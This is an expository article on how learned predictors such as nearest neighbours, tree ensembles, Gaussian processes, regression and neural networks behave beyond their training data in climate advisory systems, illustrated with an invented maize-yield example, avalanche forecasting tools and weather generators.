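# When learned predictors leave their training range: advisory systems in a changing climate

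## Advisory systems, covariate shift and a changing climate

An advisory system uses measurements and forecasts to predict something people need to plan for, such as a harvest, a flood level or avalanche danger, and turns the prediction into a recommendation. Farmers receive such advice before sowing. In 2025, for instance, Precision Development sent monsoon-onset messages to farmers in India. Avalanche services issue advice through the winter, and flood agencies issue it when a river rises.

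Many of these systems use a learned predictor, a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. A process-based model instead calculates the outcome from physical or biological equations. Learned predictors need little computing power and are often accurate, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Climate change brings temperatures, rainfall and snow conditions that are not in the archives, and a learned predictor can be badly wrong about these without any visible sign of error.

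### From input to decision

Advisory systems usually have an advice threshold, the predicted value at which the recommendation changes. People then decide what to do, and forecasts do affect their decisions. In a randomised trial of monsoon forecasts in 250 Indian villages, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) found that farmers who received a better forecast than they had expected cultivated more land and spent more on inputs, while those who received a worse one cultivated less and turned to other business. Rosenzweig and Udry (2013), in *Forecasting Profitability*, found that Indian farmers' planting investments followed the official monsoon forecast more strongly in areas where it had skill, and not at all where it had none. This is sensible, but it means that people will rely most on a system with a good record, even when that record is no longer a guide to its accuracy.

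Because advice changes at a threshold, a larger prediction error does not always do more harm. Suppose a system changes its advice at 5 tonnes per hectare (t/ha). Predicting 9 t/ha when the true value is 6 does not change the advice, but the smaller error of predicting 5.5 when the true value is 3.5 reverses it. A reversal does little harm when the true value is very close to a well-placed threshold, because either choice would serve about equally well there. The most harmful errors occur when the true value is far from the threshold and the prediction falls on the other side.

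The direction of a forecast error also matters. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared day-ahead temperature forecasts with deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017. Forecasts that were wrongly mild raised mortality, but forecasts that were wrongly extreme did not lower it, so the two kinds of error do not cancel. Mortality risk was also convex in the forecast error, meaning that each further degree of error did more damage than the one before. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the spread of the errors would save 2,200 lives a year. Unexpected extreme heat was deadlier than extreme heat that had been forecast. An average error over all days hides most of this because it gives an ordinary day the same weight as the first day of a heatwave. Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*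 that the climate scientist Erich Fischer considers accurate forecasts most necessary in the run-up to a possible record, since they trigger the early warnings.

### Covariate shift, within the support and beyond it

The inputs to a prediction, such as temperature, rainfall and snow depth, are called covariates and written x. The outcome, here the yield, is written y. The training data are past pairs of x and y drawn from a distribution P, and the cases the system is used on come from a distribution Q. The support of a distribution is the region of input space where its data can fall.

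Interpolation is prediction for an input that lies among the training cases, and extrapolation is prediction for an input outside the region they cover. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) attribute both the strength and the weakness of flexible methods to the fact that they assume almost nothing about the process behind the data. This lets the methods follow any pattern where training cases are dense, but leaves their predictions arbitrary where there are none.

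Any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x)

Covariate shift is a change in the second factor alone:

Q(x, y) = P(y | x) · Q(x), with Q(x) different from P(x)

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but a given input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. In his chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Amos Storkey credits the term to Hidetoshi Shimodaira and illustrates it with the risk of lung cancer given a person's smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk for someone with given habits. A predictor that had captured P(y | x) exactly would need no correction. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the assumption suits cases in which the inputs cause the outcome. Maize yield is such a case, because summer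 heat affects the crop.

The severity of the shift depends on where inputs from Q fall relative to P. The density ratio, Q(x) / P(x), measures how much more common an input is in use than it was in training. If hot seasons made up a tenth of the archive and now make up half of all seasons, their density ratio is 5. The predictor may perform poorly on them because it had few to learn from, but an engineer can give the hot seasons in the archive more weight. Outside the support of P, the denominator is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there are no past cases to weight.

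Outside the range of the training data, the assumption of a fixed relation between inputs and yield can no longer be tested with those data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the training distribution determines P(y | x) only where it produces inputs. Two yield curves that agree up to the hottest past temperature and diverge above it fit the training distribution equally well, so no amount of data from that distribution can show which one is right, or whether the true curve has moved since. Anyone who claims that the relation "stays the same" at an unseen temperature has to defend that claim with knowledge about plants. Engelke and colleagues conclude more generally that any statistical guarantee in a region without data requires added assumptions.

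Predictors can face extrapolation even without covariate shift. In a stable climate, a 30-year archive will usually lack a once-in-a-century summer, because a finite sample rarely reaches the edges of the distribution it was drawn from. Warming makes predictors extrapolate regularly instead of occasionally.

### When the same temperature brings a different yield

Climate change can also alter the first factor, P(y | x). Plants use carbon dioxide in photosynthesis, so a higher concentration may raise the yield at a given temperature. A new variety may tolerate heat that ruined the old one. A pest that now survives the milder winters may destroy part of the crop in a summer of ordinary warmth. In each case the same input leads to a different outcome. This changed relation is called concept shift, and covariate shift no longer describes the problem. Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026)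 state in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* that climate change changes both factors.

Schlenker and Roberts (2009), in *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, matched maize yields from most US counties between 1950 and 2005 with the time the crop spent at each degree of temperature. Yields rose gently up to 29 °C and fell steeply above it. Replacing one full day at 29 °C with one at 40 °C reduced the predicted yield for the year by about 7 per cent. The threshold was the same in 1950–1977 as in 1978–2005, but average yields were about twice as high in the second period. A predictor that had learned tonnes per hectare from temperature alone in the first period would have predicted roughly half the true yield in the second, even at temperatures common in its training data. Schlenker and Roberts avoided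 this by modelling the technological trend separately, and the effect of heat then carried over from one period to the next. They could not account for carbon dioxide, and they allow that breeders may yet produce more heat-tolerant maize, so the stability of the threshold up to 2005 is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that it will hold.

Whether a relation has changed therefore depends partly on which covariates are included. Storkey warns that a change in a hidden cause can invalidate the learned P(y | x) however well the predictor performed before. One remedy is to measure the hidden cause and add it to the inputs. Yield given temperature, variety and carbon dioxide may well be a fixed relation even though yield given temperature was not. But the concentration of carbon dioxide rises from year to year, so every new season lies outside the archive's range on that covariate, and the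 predictor must extrapolate. This is still some improvement, because an operator can see an unfamiliar input on the day it arrives, whereas a changed relation at familiar inputs shows only in the outcomes, after the harvest.

### Why warming keeps producing novel conditions

Novel conditions are climate or weather states with no close match in the record. The plainest kind is a single variable beyond its past range, and the mathematics of records gives the frequency with which that happens. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, start from a stable climate with independent years. Each of n years is then equally likely to be the hottest, so the latest one sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution. After 31 seasons, the 32nd has a chance of about 3.1 per cent. Now let the mean rise by ν a year while temperatures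 scatter around it in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a small trend and a long series, the chance becomes approximately

1/n + (ν/σ) · (2√π / e²) · √(ln(n² / 8π))

The first term shrinks quickly as the archive grows, but the second hardly depends on n. With warming of 0.02 °C a year and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the formula gives a chance of about 5 per cent for the 32nd season and about 3.3 per cent for the 100th, compared with 1 per cent for the 100th in a stable climate. A longer archive therefore does much less to make surprises rarer in a warming climate than in a stable one.

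Fischer and colleagues report that all-time daily heat records on land were about 4.1 times as frequent in 2016–2024 as they would be in a stable climate, and 6.2 times as frequent in 2024 alone. Records for one-day rainfall were more than 40 per cent more frequent than in a stable climate. The signal for drought remains unclear. All-time cold records occurred at half the stable rate or less, so most novel temperatures are hot, and the cold extremes in the archive become less relevant. The year 2025 was one of the three hottest on record, and Fortune (2025) reported that the three-year average had passed 1.5 °C above preindustrial levels for the first time.

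The ratio ν/σ is higher for monthly and seasonal averages than for daily values, because averages vary less from year to year but warm at about the same rate. Averages therefore break records more often relative to a stable climate, as do temperatures in the tropics, where variability is low. A system that takes seasonal mean temperature as its input will leave its training range sooner than the counts of daily records suggest. Faster warming also makes records more frequent. In projections for the end of the century, the ratio of daily heat records on land to the number expected in a stable climate reaches 15.7 under one high-emission scenario. It is only about 1.8 under the lowest-emission scenario, where temperatures stabilise and the archives come to cover the new range.

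Some temperature records are broken by wide margins. According to Tandon, the 2021 heatwave in north-western North America broke local records by up to 5 °C. A season several degrees hotter than any before it has no close match in the archive, unlike one that is hotter by only a tenth of a degree.

Familiar values can also occur in an unfamiliar combination, a kind of novelty that is harder to see. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) distinguishes a shift in one variable from a shift in the joint distribution. The joint distribution can shift while each variable stays within its old range. If all the hot Julys in an archive were wet, a hot, dry July would pass separate range checks on temperature and rainfall even though the archive contains nothing like it. Schlenker and Roberts found that maize yields fell less steeply above the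 threshold where June and July had brought plenty of rain, so a predictor trained on hot, wet summers would overestimate yields in a hot, dry one. Warming creates such combinations because it changes some variables and not others. An April day may be as warm as a May day used to be, but it still has April's day length. Sometimes both kinds of novelty coincide, as in Germany's 2018 growing season, which set records for both heat and dryness.

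### The maize advisory

An invented example makes it possible to calculate exactly what each predictor does. A maize advisory has 31 past seasons on file. Their temperatures lie evenly spaced, one every 0.2 °C, from 26 to 32 °C. The true yield is 8 t/ha at any temperature up to 30 °C, and above that it falls by 0.8 t/ha for every degree:

- up to 30 °C: yield = 8
- above 30 °C: yield = 8 − 0.8 × (temperature − 30)

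The curve simplifies the one that Schlenker and Roberts estimated. It is flat where theirs rises gently, uses a single seasonal temperature instead of hours of exposure, and has no random scatter. Of the 31 seasons, 21 fall on the flat part, with yields of 8 t/ha. The other ten, from 30.2 to 32 °C, fall at the start of the decline, and the hottest of them still yielded 6.4 t/ha.

Before sowing, the system receives the temperature of the coming season, predicts the yield, and recommends a hardier variety if the prediction is below 5 t/ha. The true yield curve crosses 5 t/ha at 33.75 °C. No recorded season came near that temperature, so the archive contains no cases in which the hardier variety was the right advice.

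Then a season of 35 °C arrives, 3 °C above the hottest on file. No new pest, new variety or carbon dioxide effect has changed the relation between temperature and yield, so this is pure covariate shift, with the new input beyond the training range. The true yield is 8 − 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 t/ha, and the farmer should plant the hardier variety. The system will not recommend it if its prediction is too high by 1 t/ha or more.

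## How each kind of predictor behaves beyond its data

The maize advisory's advice for the 35 °C season depends on which predictor it runs. Predictors that fit the 31 past seasons about equally well can differ by more than 3 t/ha at 35 °C, where there are no past yields to constrain them. Each predictor's behavior there is determined mostly by its formula, so an engineer can calculate the error in advance.

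### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour predictor (k-NN) compares a new input with every past case, picks the k cases most like it and averages their outcomes:

ŷ(x) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k

Here ŷ(x) is the prediction, and y₁ to yₖ are the outcomes of the k training cases closest to x. Meteorologists call this the analogue method. With several covariates, the distance is usually √(Σ pᵢ·Δᵢ²), where Δᵢ is the difference in covariate i and pᵢ is a weight for that covariate's importance.

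An average always lies between the smallest and largest of its terms, so the prediction can never be worse than the worst recorded outcome or better than the best. This limit also applies to versions that give closer neighbours more weight, as long as the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

The neighbours also stop changing beyond the edge of the data. For any temperature above 31.5 °C, the five nearest seasons in the maize archive are those at 31.2, 31.4, 31.6, 31.8 and 32.0 °C. Their yields are 7.04, 6.88, 6.72, 6.56 and 6.40 t/ha, so with k = 5 the prediction is 6.72 t/ha at both 35 °C and 40 °C. The true yield is 4.0 t/ha at 35 °C and zero at 40 °C, so the errors are 2.72 and 6.72 t/ha.

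Above 31.5 °C the error is 0.8 × (temperature − 31.6), the slope of the true curve times the distance to the neighbours' average temperature. At 32 °C the error is 0.32 t/ha, so a check on the hottest season on file would look reassuring. Up to 33.75 °C the error does no harm, because the ordinary variety is still the right choice. Above that temperature the advice is always wrong, because the predictor continues to recommend the ordinary variety however hot the season is.

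Tuning does not help much. The prediction at 35 °C is 6.40 t/ha with k = 1 and 7.12 t/ha with k = 10. Weighting the five neighbours by the inverse of their distance gives 6.70 t/ha. The lowest yield in the training data is 6.4 t/ha, so no choice of k or weights can bring the prediction down to the advice threshold of 5 t/ha.

With several covariates, an input that keeps moving away from the data in a fixed direction also ends up with a permanent set of neighbours, the k past cases furthest in that direction. An extreme value in one covariate can also outweigh the others. If a season is far hotter than any on file, small temperature differences between past seasons change the squared distance a great deal, while rainfall counts for no more than before. The program then picks neighbours almost by temperature alone, and may match a hot, dry season with warm, wet ones.

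### What avalanche services have learned from the method

Avalanche services have used nearest neighbours in their daily work since the 1980s. Buser (1989), in *Two Years Experience of Operational Avalanche Forecasting Using the Nearest Neighbours Method*, describes two winters in which the safety patrol of the Parsenn ski area at Davos, Switzerland, ran a program called NXD. A patrolman typed in 13 values for the day's weather and snow, and the program listed the ten most similar days of the past 20 years with the avalanches recorded on each. Climate change threatens both of the assumptions Buser states for the method, which are that the same weather and similar snow always bring the same avalanche activity and that the archive contains days very similar to today.

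The printout gave each past day a "nearness" score, the sum of its squared differences from the current day, so a low score meant a close match. It also gave the scores of the two preceding days. On 2 March 1988 the ten neighbours scored between 7.0 and 16.4, all closer matches than the previous day, which scored 19.6. Ten high scores would have been a warning to the patrol that the day had no good precedent.

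Neighbours with good scores were not always useful, though. On 18 December 1987, a warm and rainy day, there were small avalanches across the whole area. Only one of the ten neighbours had recorded avalanches, although the scores were good (8.3 to 13.1, against 14.7 for the previous day). To match the midwinter rain, the program had picked seven of the ten from May, June, October or November, when nobody was likely to record an avalanche. A patrolman who knew this could disregard the missing records, but an automatic count would have put the probability of avalanches at 10 per cent.

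After heavy snowfall, the patrol rarely started with the list because the men already knew what to do. They consulted it later in the day to check their work, and sometimes found a slope on it that they had not thought of.

The successor program, NXD2000, kept the method and also left the judgement to the forecaster. Services in Switzerland, Austria, Kazakhstan and the United States installed it (Gassner, Etter and colleagues, *NXD2000*, 2000). *Nearest neighbour models for local and regional avalanche forecasting* (Gassner and Brabec, 2002) reports its performance on 32 winters of Parsenn data. A day with avalanches had on average 4.1 avalanche days among its ten neighbours, and a day without had 1.6. But Gassner and colleagues counted 292 misses, avalanche days with fewer than two such neighbours, which made up nearly a fifth of all avalanche days. Most of these misses probably had little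 to do with novel conditions, since Gassner and Brabec found on a first look that most such days had produced only one or two small slabs.

One refinement in NXD2000 makes unfamiliar days harder to spot. Before calculating distances, the program transforms the snow temperature TS into 20 · tanh(0.2 · TS), a curve that is steep just below freezing and almost flat in deep cold. Snow temperatures of −2 and −5 °C end up 7.6 units apart, but −15 and −25 °C end up only 0.1 apart. The program applies a similar curve to snow height, which levels off once the snow covers rocks and bushes, so it treats a snowpack 1 m above the rocks almost the same as one 4 m above them. This helps it choose useful neighbours, because further depth matters less for avalanches once the ground is smooth. But a record snow depth then adds almost nothing to the distance, so a day without precedent can still get a good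 score.

A regional version, NXD-REG, does average its neighbours automatically, and it failed in the same way as the maize advisory. It takes the official danger levels, on a five-level scale, from the ten nearest days in an archive of ten winters ending in 1996/97 (Brabec and Meister, 2001, *A nearest-neighbor model for regional avalanche forecasting*). In a cross-validation at a station above Davos, the program matched the official level on 52 per cent of days and came within one level on 96 per cent. Brabec and Meister then reran it on selected situations, including some from the winter of 1998/99, when the highest level, "very high", was appropriate for a large part of Switzerland. The program could not predict that level, because its database contained no similar situations.

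The cut-offs between levels could not solve this problem. An earlier version had tended to underestimate the danger, so Brabec and Meister set the cut-offs so that each level was as common in the forecasts as in the archive. That corrects the bias in a stable climate, but in a changing one it holds the forecasts to the old frequencies.

NXD-REG also underestimated the danger for much of the winter of 1989/90, but for a different reason. Weak layers had formed in a shallow snowpack, and the program did not take snow stability as an input. The distance to the neighbours could not reveal the problem, because the values it did receive could still have been ordinary.

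Heierli, Purves and colleagues, in *Verification of nearest-neighbours interpretations in avalanche forecasting*, examined whether the share of avalanche days among a day's ten nearest neighbours can be read as the probability of an avalanche. They used 1,048 days from a Swiss service that protects roads, railways and settlements, and 1,284 days from a Scottish service for mountaineers. Where there were enough days to judge, avalanches occurred about as often as the share implied, but too few days had high shares. Avalanches occurred on 7 per cent of the Swiss days, and only 15 Swiss days had more than four avalanche days among their neighbours. None had more than six, so the estimated probability never exceeded 60 per cent. In the Scottish data, avalanches became no more frequent as the number of avalanche days among the neighbours rose above five.

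The Swiss forecaster also rated 64 per cent of the lists useful or very useful on days with avalanches, 12 per cent misleading and 2 per cent severely wrong. A forecaster who reads a list can conclude that today is worse than any of the ten days on it, but the average of those days can never be worse than the worst of them. This is a good reason to show the neighbours, and not only their mean, to an expert wherever one is available.

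Buser also saw a problem that good advice creates. If warnings keep skiers off a dangerous slope, no skier triggers an avalanche there, and the archive records a quiet day. After enough such days, the neighbours will make the same conditions look safe. The relation between weather and recorded avalanches will then have changed, even though the snow behaves as before.

### Weather generators and the perturbation remedy

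Hydrologists also use k-NN in weather generators, which produce long artificial series of daily weather with the same statistics as a real record, so that engineers can study rare floods and droughts. *Simulation of historical temperatures using a multi-site, multivariate block resampling algorithm* (King, McLeod and Simonovic, 2012) describes the usual procedure. The program compares the current simulated day with past days from about the same time of year and keeps the K closest matches. It then draws one at random, with the closest most likely to be drawn, and uses its weather for the next day. A 27-year record and a 14-day window give 404 candidates. The recommended K is the square root of that number, about 20, and the closest of the 20 has a 28 per cent chance of being drawn.

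Every simulated day is thus a copy of a recorded one. King and colleagues call the inability to simulate values outside the record a major drawback, and cite developers of such generators who had pointed it out since 1994. The three highest temperatures in the record are also the three highest in the simulation. An engineer could generate 675 years of weather from 27 years of data, and no day would be hotter than the hottest recorded day.

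In 2006, Sharif and Burn introduced a remedy called perturbation, which adds random noise to each copied rainfall amount so that the generator can produce amounts between and beyond the recorded values. The noise follows a normal distribution. A standard formula for smoothing data into a continuous curve sets its width, and a cap on the width prevents negative rainfall. Perturbation worked less well for temperature. When Eum and Simonovic applied it in a later version, the generator still produced unrealistic values, even with a cap.

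King and colleagues therefore used a milder form. Their simulated temperature is

y = λx + (1 − λ)Z

where x is the copied temperature and Z is a random value from a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation s, the spread among the K neighbours. They set λ to 0.9. The formula then amounts to adding noise with a standard deviation of one tenth of s. If the neighbours vary by 4 °C, the typical change is 0.4 °C, and a simulated day will rarely beat the record by much more than a degree. This is reasonable for filling out the variability of a past climate, but small beside the margins of up to 5 °C in the North American heatwave of 2021.

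Adding noise to the maize advisory's predictions would not correct them. Noise can make the predictions more varied, but it contains no information about whether yields are rising or falling. It raises predictions as often as it lowers them, so their average stays at 6.72 t/ha. The yields of the five neighbours have a standard deviation of about 0.25 t/ha, and the true yield at 35 °C is more than ten standard deviations below their mean.

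### Random forests and boosted trees

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the season was hotter than 31.1 °C. For each final group, it predicts the average outcome of the group's training cases. A split needs training cases on both sides, so the highest possible split in the maize archive lies between 31.8 and 32.0 °C. All hotter seasons fall into the same group and receive the same prediction.

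A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the archive. Beyond the archive's temperature range, each tree predicts a constant, so the forest does too, and its prediction cannot leave the range of past outcomes. If each tree keeps splitting until it has separated every season, then for any temperature above 32 °C it predicts the yield of the hottest season in its resample. That is the 32 °C season in about 64 per cent of trees and a slightly cooler one in the others. The forest therefore predicts 6.49 t/ha, which is 2.49 t/ha too high at 35 °C.

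Boosting adds trees together, each correcting the remaining errors of those before it. The sum is also constant beyond the last split on temperature, so further warming does not change the prediction. If the boosted trees reproduce the archive exactly, they predict 6.40 t/ha for every season above 32 °C. The sum can fall outside the range of past outcomes when familiar values occur in a new combination. For example, a deduction for heat and a deduction for drought can together bring the predicted yield below any on file.

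Trees give less warning than k-NN. They don't calculate distance to the training cases, so their ordinary output doesn't distinguish 33 °C from 40 °C. Predictions from the individual trees in the maize forest also vary no more at 40 °C than at 33 °C, so their spread gives no warning either.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, the value it predicts without data, and adjusts that value towards the outcomes of similar past cases. A function called the kernel determines how strongly each case counts. With a stationary kernel, this depends only on the difference between the past input and the new one, and for the usual choices it fades to zero as the difference grows. Far from the data, the prediction therefore returns to the prior mean.

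The exponential kernel, e^(−d/ℓ), allows an exact calculation for the maize archive. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the influence of a past season fades with the distance d. As the example has no random scatter, the prediction above 32 °C depends only on the hottest season:

prediction = μ + e^(−d/ℓ) · (6.4 − μ)

Here μ is the prior mean and d is the number of degrees above 32 °C. Suppose an engineer sets μ to the average of all past yields, 7.72 t/ha, and ℓ to 1 °C. The predicted yield is then 6.40 t/ha at 32 °C, 7.23 at 33 °C and 7.65 at 35 °C. The prediction rises with temperature, and its error at 35 °C, 3.65 t/ha, is larger than k-NN's.

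The outcome depends heavily on the prior mean, which hardly matters within the data. With a prior mean of zero, the same calculation gives 0.32 t/ha at 35 °C, and the system recommends the hardier variety. This advice would be right only by accident, because the process would also predict a near-total crop failure for an unusually cool season. The prior mean should therefore be a value that the operator is willing to issue as a forecast when the data offer no guidance. One advantage of Gaussian processes is that their stated uncertainty grows as the prediction returns to the prior mean.

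### Linear and local linear regression

Linear regression fits a straight line and continues it indefinitely, so it can predict outcomes worse than any in its data. Whether it does so early enough to be useful depends on the seasons used for the fit. A line through all 31 maize seasons averages the flat part of the curve with the decline, so it falls by only 0.21 t/ha per degree. At 35 °C it predicts 6.44 t/ha, hardly better than k-NN, and its prediction does not cross the advice threshold until 41.8 °C.

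Local linear regression fits a line only to the cases nearest the new input. The last five seasons lie exactly on the decline, so the slope is −0.8 t/ha per degree and the prediction at 35 °C is 6.72 − 0.8 × 3.4 = 4.0 t/ha, which is the true yield. k-NN predicted 6.72 t/ha from the same five seasons because it uses only their average and ignores their trend.

The local line predicts well in this example because the true decline continues unchanged. If the crop failed completely above 34 °C, the 31 past seasons would look the same and the line would still predict 4.0 t/ha at 35 °C. The farmer would still plant the hardier variety, but an agency that used this prediction to plan grain supplies would count on a harvest that never came. If yields instead levelled off at 6 t/ha, the system would recommend the hardier variety when it wasn't needed.

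Random scatter also makes the local line unreliable, because five seasons within 0.8 °C of one another determine a slope poorly. Suppose real yields varied around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 t/ha. The local prediction at 35 °C would then have a standard error of 2.7 t/ha and would fall on the wrong side of the threshold about 36 per cent of the time. Fitting the line to all ten seasons of the decline would reduce the standard error to 1.1 t/ha and the share of wrong advice to about 18 per cent. k-NN would have a standard error of only 0.2 t/ha, but its predictions would centre on the wrong value, so its advice would almost always be wrong. For the maize advisory, the line is clearly preferable despite its larger standard error, provided someone has good agronomic reasons to expect the decline to continue.

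### Neural networks

Neural networks are harder to predict, and two prominent studies appear to contradict each other. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so an input moving away from the origin in a straight line eventually reaches the last piece. They proved how quickly this happens for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width, then tested networks of various widths and depths. Just outside the training data, a straight line already explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions along each direction.

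A network that extrapolates in a straight line can still predict the wrong values. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They proved that the idealised network recovers a linear function if it has enough training data in every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors grew much larger when the data omitted some directions or held one input constant. Climate archives often have both defects, since they may lack hot, dry summers and carbon dioxide hardly varies over a few years.

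The maize curve is not linear over its whole range, so the proof does not guarantee that a network will continue with the correct slope of −0.8. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models underestimate such extremes. It gives an example of networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and behave arbitrarily outside it. A network's behavior outside its data also depends on the type of unit it uses. Units based on the tanh function level off for large inputs, so a network made of them eventually predicts a constant, much like a forest.

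Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different result for inputs with very many dimensions, mainly images. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions drifted towards a constant. This constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would give the smallest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With squared error, this is the mean of the training outcomes, 7.72 t/ha in the maize archive. For a network that predicts category probabilities, it is the frequency of each category in the archive, which meteorologists call climatology.

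Kang and colleagues observed this drift on eight datasets, with three loss functions and several network designs. Their explanation is that training tunes each layer to the patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, which together come close to the optimal constant. The drift is only a tendency. It did not occur with adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, and they say that they cannot yet tell when to rely on it.

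The two results are consistent because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit along a straight line, so the signal grows with it. Kang and colleagues use distorted images, which keep roughly the usual range of pixel values and differ mainly in their pattern. Their theory also limits the size of the inputs. It describes a ReLU network without biases in the inner layers, where doubling the input doubles the signal passed on. If the inputs could grow, the same network's output would follow a straight line.

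When a season is hotter than any on record, an advisory system receives an unusually large input, and the predictions of a ReLU network with a few covariates will probably continue in a straight line. When a weather map has ordinary values in an unusual pattern, a deep network's predictions may move towards the average outcome. To see how a particular network behaves, an engineer can raise one covariate step by step beyond its past range while holding the others fixed, and plot the predictions.

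Kang and colleagues suggest using the drift toward a constant by choosing a training target for which that constant leads to a cautious action. In their experiment, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. A network that predicted these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The design works only if the cautious action has the higher average reward in the training data. In the maize archive the ordinary variety was the right choice in all 31 seasons, so a network that fell back on average rewards would recommend it in the seasons when it fails.

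### Behaviour and visible signs compared

For comparison, the true yield at 35 °C is 4.0 t/ha, and the advice threshold is 5.

| Predictor | Behaviour outside the data | Maize prediction at 35 °C | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, k = 5 | Repeats the average of the same edge cases | 6.72 t/ha | Distance to the neighbours grows; the same neighbours keep appearing |
| k-NN weather generator | Copies recorded days; perturbation adds a small margin | Does not apply | Without perturbation, the simulated maximum never exceeds the recorded one |
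| Random forest | Constant beyond the last split | 6.49 t/ha | Identical predictions for different inputs; no distance in the output |
| Boosted trees | Constant beyond the last split; new combinations can leave the past range | 6.40 t/ha | Identical predictions for different inputs; no distance in the output |
| Gaussian process, stationary kernel | Returns to the prior mean | 7.65 t/ha with the settings above | Predictions turn back towards the prior mean while the stated uncertainty grows |
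| Linear regression, all seasons | Continues the overall slope | 6.44 t/ha | Poor fit at the hot end of the archive |
| Local linear regression, last five seasons | Continues the slope at the edge | 4.0 t/ha | Predictions outside the past range, eventually impossible ones such as negative yields; large changes if one season drops out |
| ReLU network, input far out in one direction | Becomes linear, with an uncertain slope | Depends on training | A straight line when one covariate rises; retrained networks may disagree |
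| Deep network, unfamiliar pattern in many dimensions | Often drifts towards the best constant | Does not apply, as the example has one covariate | Predictions for different inputs cluster around the archive average |

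## When past data can still support a prediction: the theory

A 35 °C season is 3 °C hotter than any in the maize archive. Many inputs in a warming climate are less extreme and fall within the archive's range, but where past cases are few. Statistical theory lets us calculate how much an archive helps predict outcomes for such inputs, and where it stops helping.

### Importance weighting

Suppose an engineer wants to know a predictor's average error in the coming climate but has outcomes only from the past one. Write p(x) and q(x) for the densities of the inputs in training and in use, and e(x) for the average error at input x. Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same in both climates. The average error in use is then

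E_Q[e(x)] = ∫ e(x) · q(x) dx = ∫ e(x) · (q(x) / p(x)) · p(x) dx = E_P[w(x) · e(x)]

where w = q/p is the density ratio. The last expression is an average over past cases, each multiplied by its weight, so the engineer can estimate it from the archive. Minimising this weighted error, instead of the ordinary one, fits the predictor to the new climate. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the identity to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

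The middle step divides by p(x), so p(x) must be positive wherever q(x) is. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this condition as the support of P containing the support of Q. If the condition fails, the formula still returns a number. Suppose half of the coming maize seasons fall between 30 and 32 °C and half between 32 and 36 °C, but no past case is above 32 °C. The weighted error then describes only the milder half. With exact densities, the gap would show up as an average weight of 0.5 instead of 1, but engineers often rescale the weights to average 1, which hides it.

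In practice the engineer has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell past inputs from new-climate inputs, using equal numbers of each. This requires no outcomes from the new climate. If the classifier gives an input probability c of coming from the new climate, the input's weight is c / (1 − c). For the hot seasons with a density ratio of 5, the best possible classifier would give c = 5/6, so their weight would be 5. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that if a classifier's predicted probabilities are close to the best possible, the resulting weights are usable once the engineer has capped the largest of them.

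### Effective sample size

A weighted average depends mostly on the few cases with large weights, which makes it noisier than a plain average. If the errors are independent and all have variance s², the weighted average Σwᵢeᵢ / Σwᵢ has variance s² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². A plain average of N cases has variance s²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted cases that would be equally informative:

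N = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² ≈ n / E_P[w²]

The approximation holds because the weights average 1 under P.

Normal distributions allow an exact calculation. Let past inputs follow N(0, 1) and new ones N(m, 1), so that the climate has moved by m standard deviations. The weight is then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and

E_P[w²] = exp(−m²) · E_P[exp(2mx)] = exp(−m²) · exp(2m²) = exp(m²)

| Shift m, in standard deviations | Mean of w² | Worth of 1,000 past cases |
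|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 18 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.12 |

For a seasonal mean temperature with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, 1 °C of warming is a shift of two standard deviations (m = 2). At m = 3, half of the new inputs lie more than three standard deviations above the old mean, but on average only 1.35 of every 1,000 past cases do. The supports still coincide and the identity holds exactly, yet the archive is useless for this purpose.

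An engineer who computes N from the weights of the archive will not get a value as low as 0.12, because the formula with the sums cannot fall below 1. At m = 3, the mean of w² comes mostly from inputs near 6, which almost never appear in 1,000 draws from N(0, 1). The computed N is therefore most inflated when the shift is largest. An increase in variance can be even worse than a shift in the mean, because the mean of w² is infinite if Q has the same mean as P but at least twice its variance.

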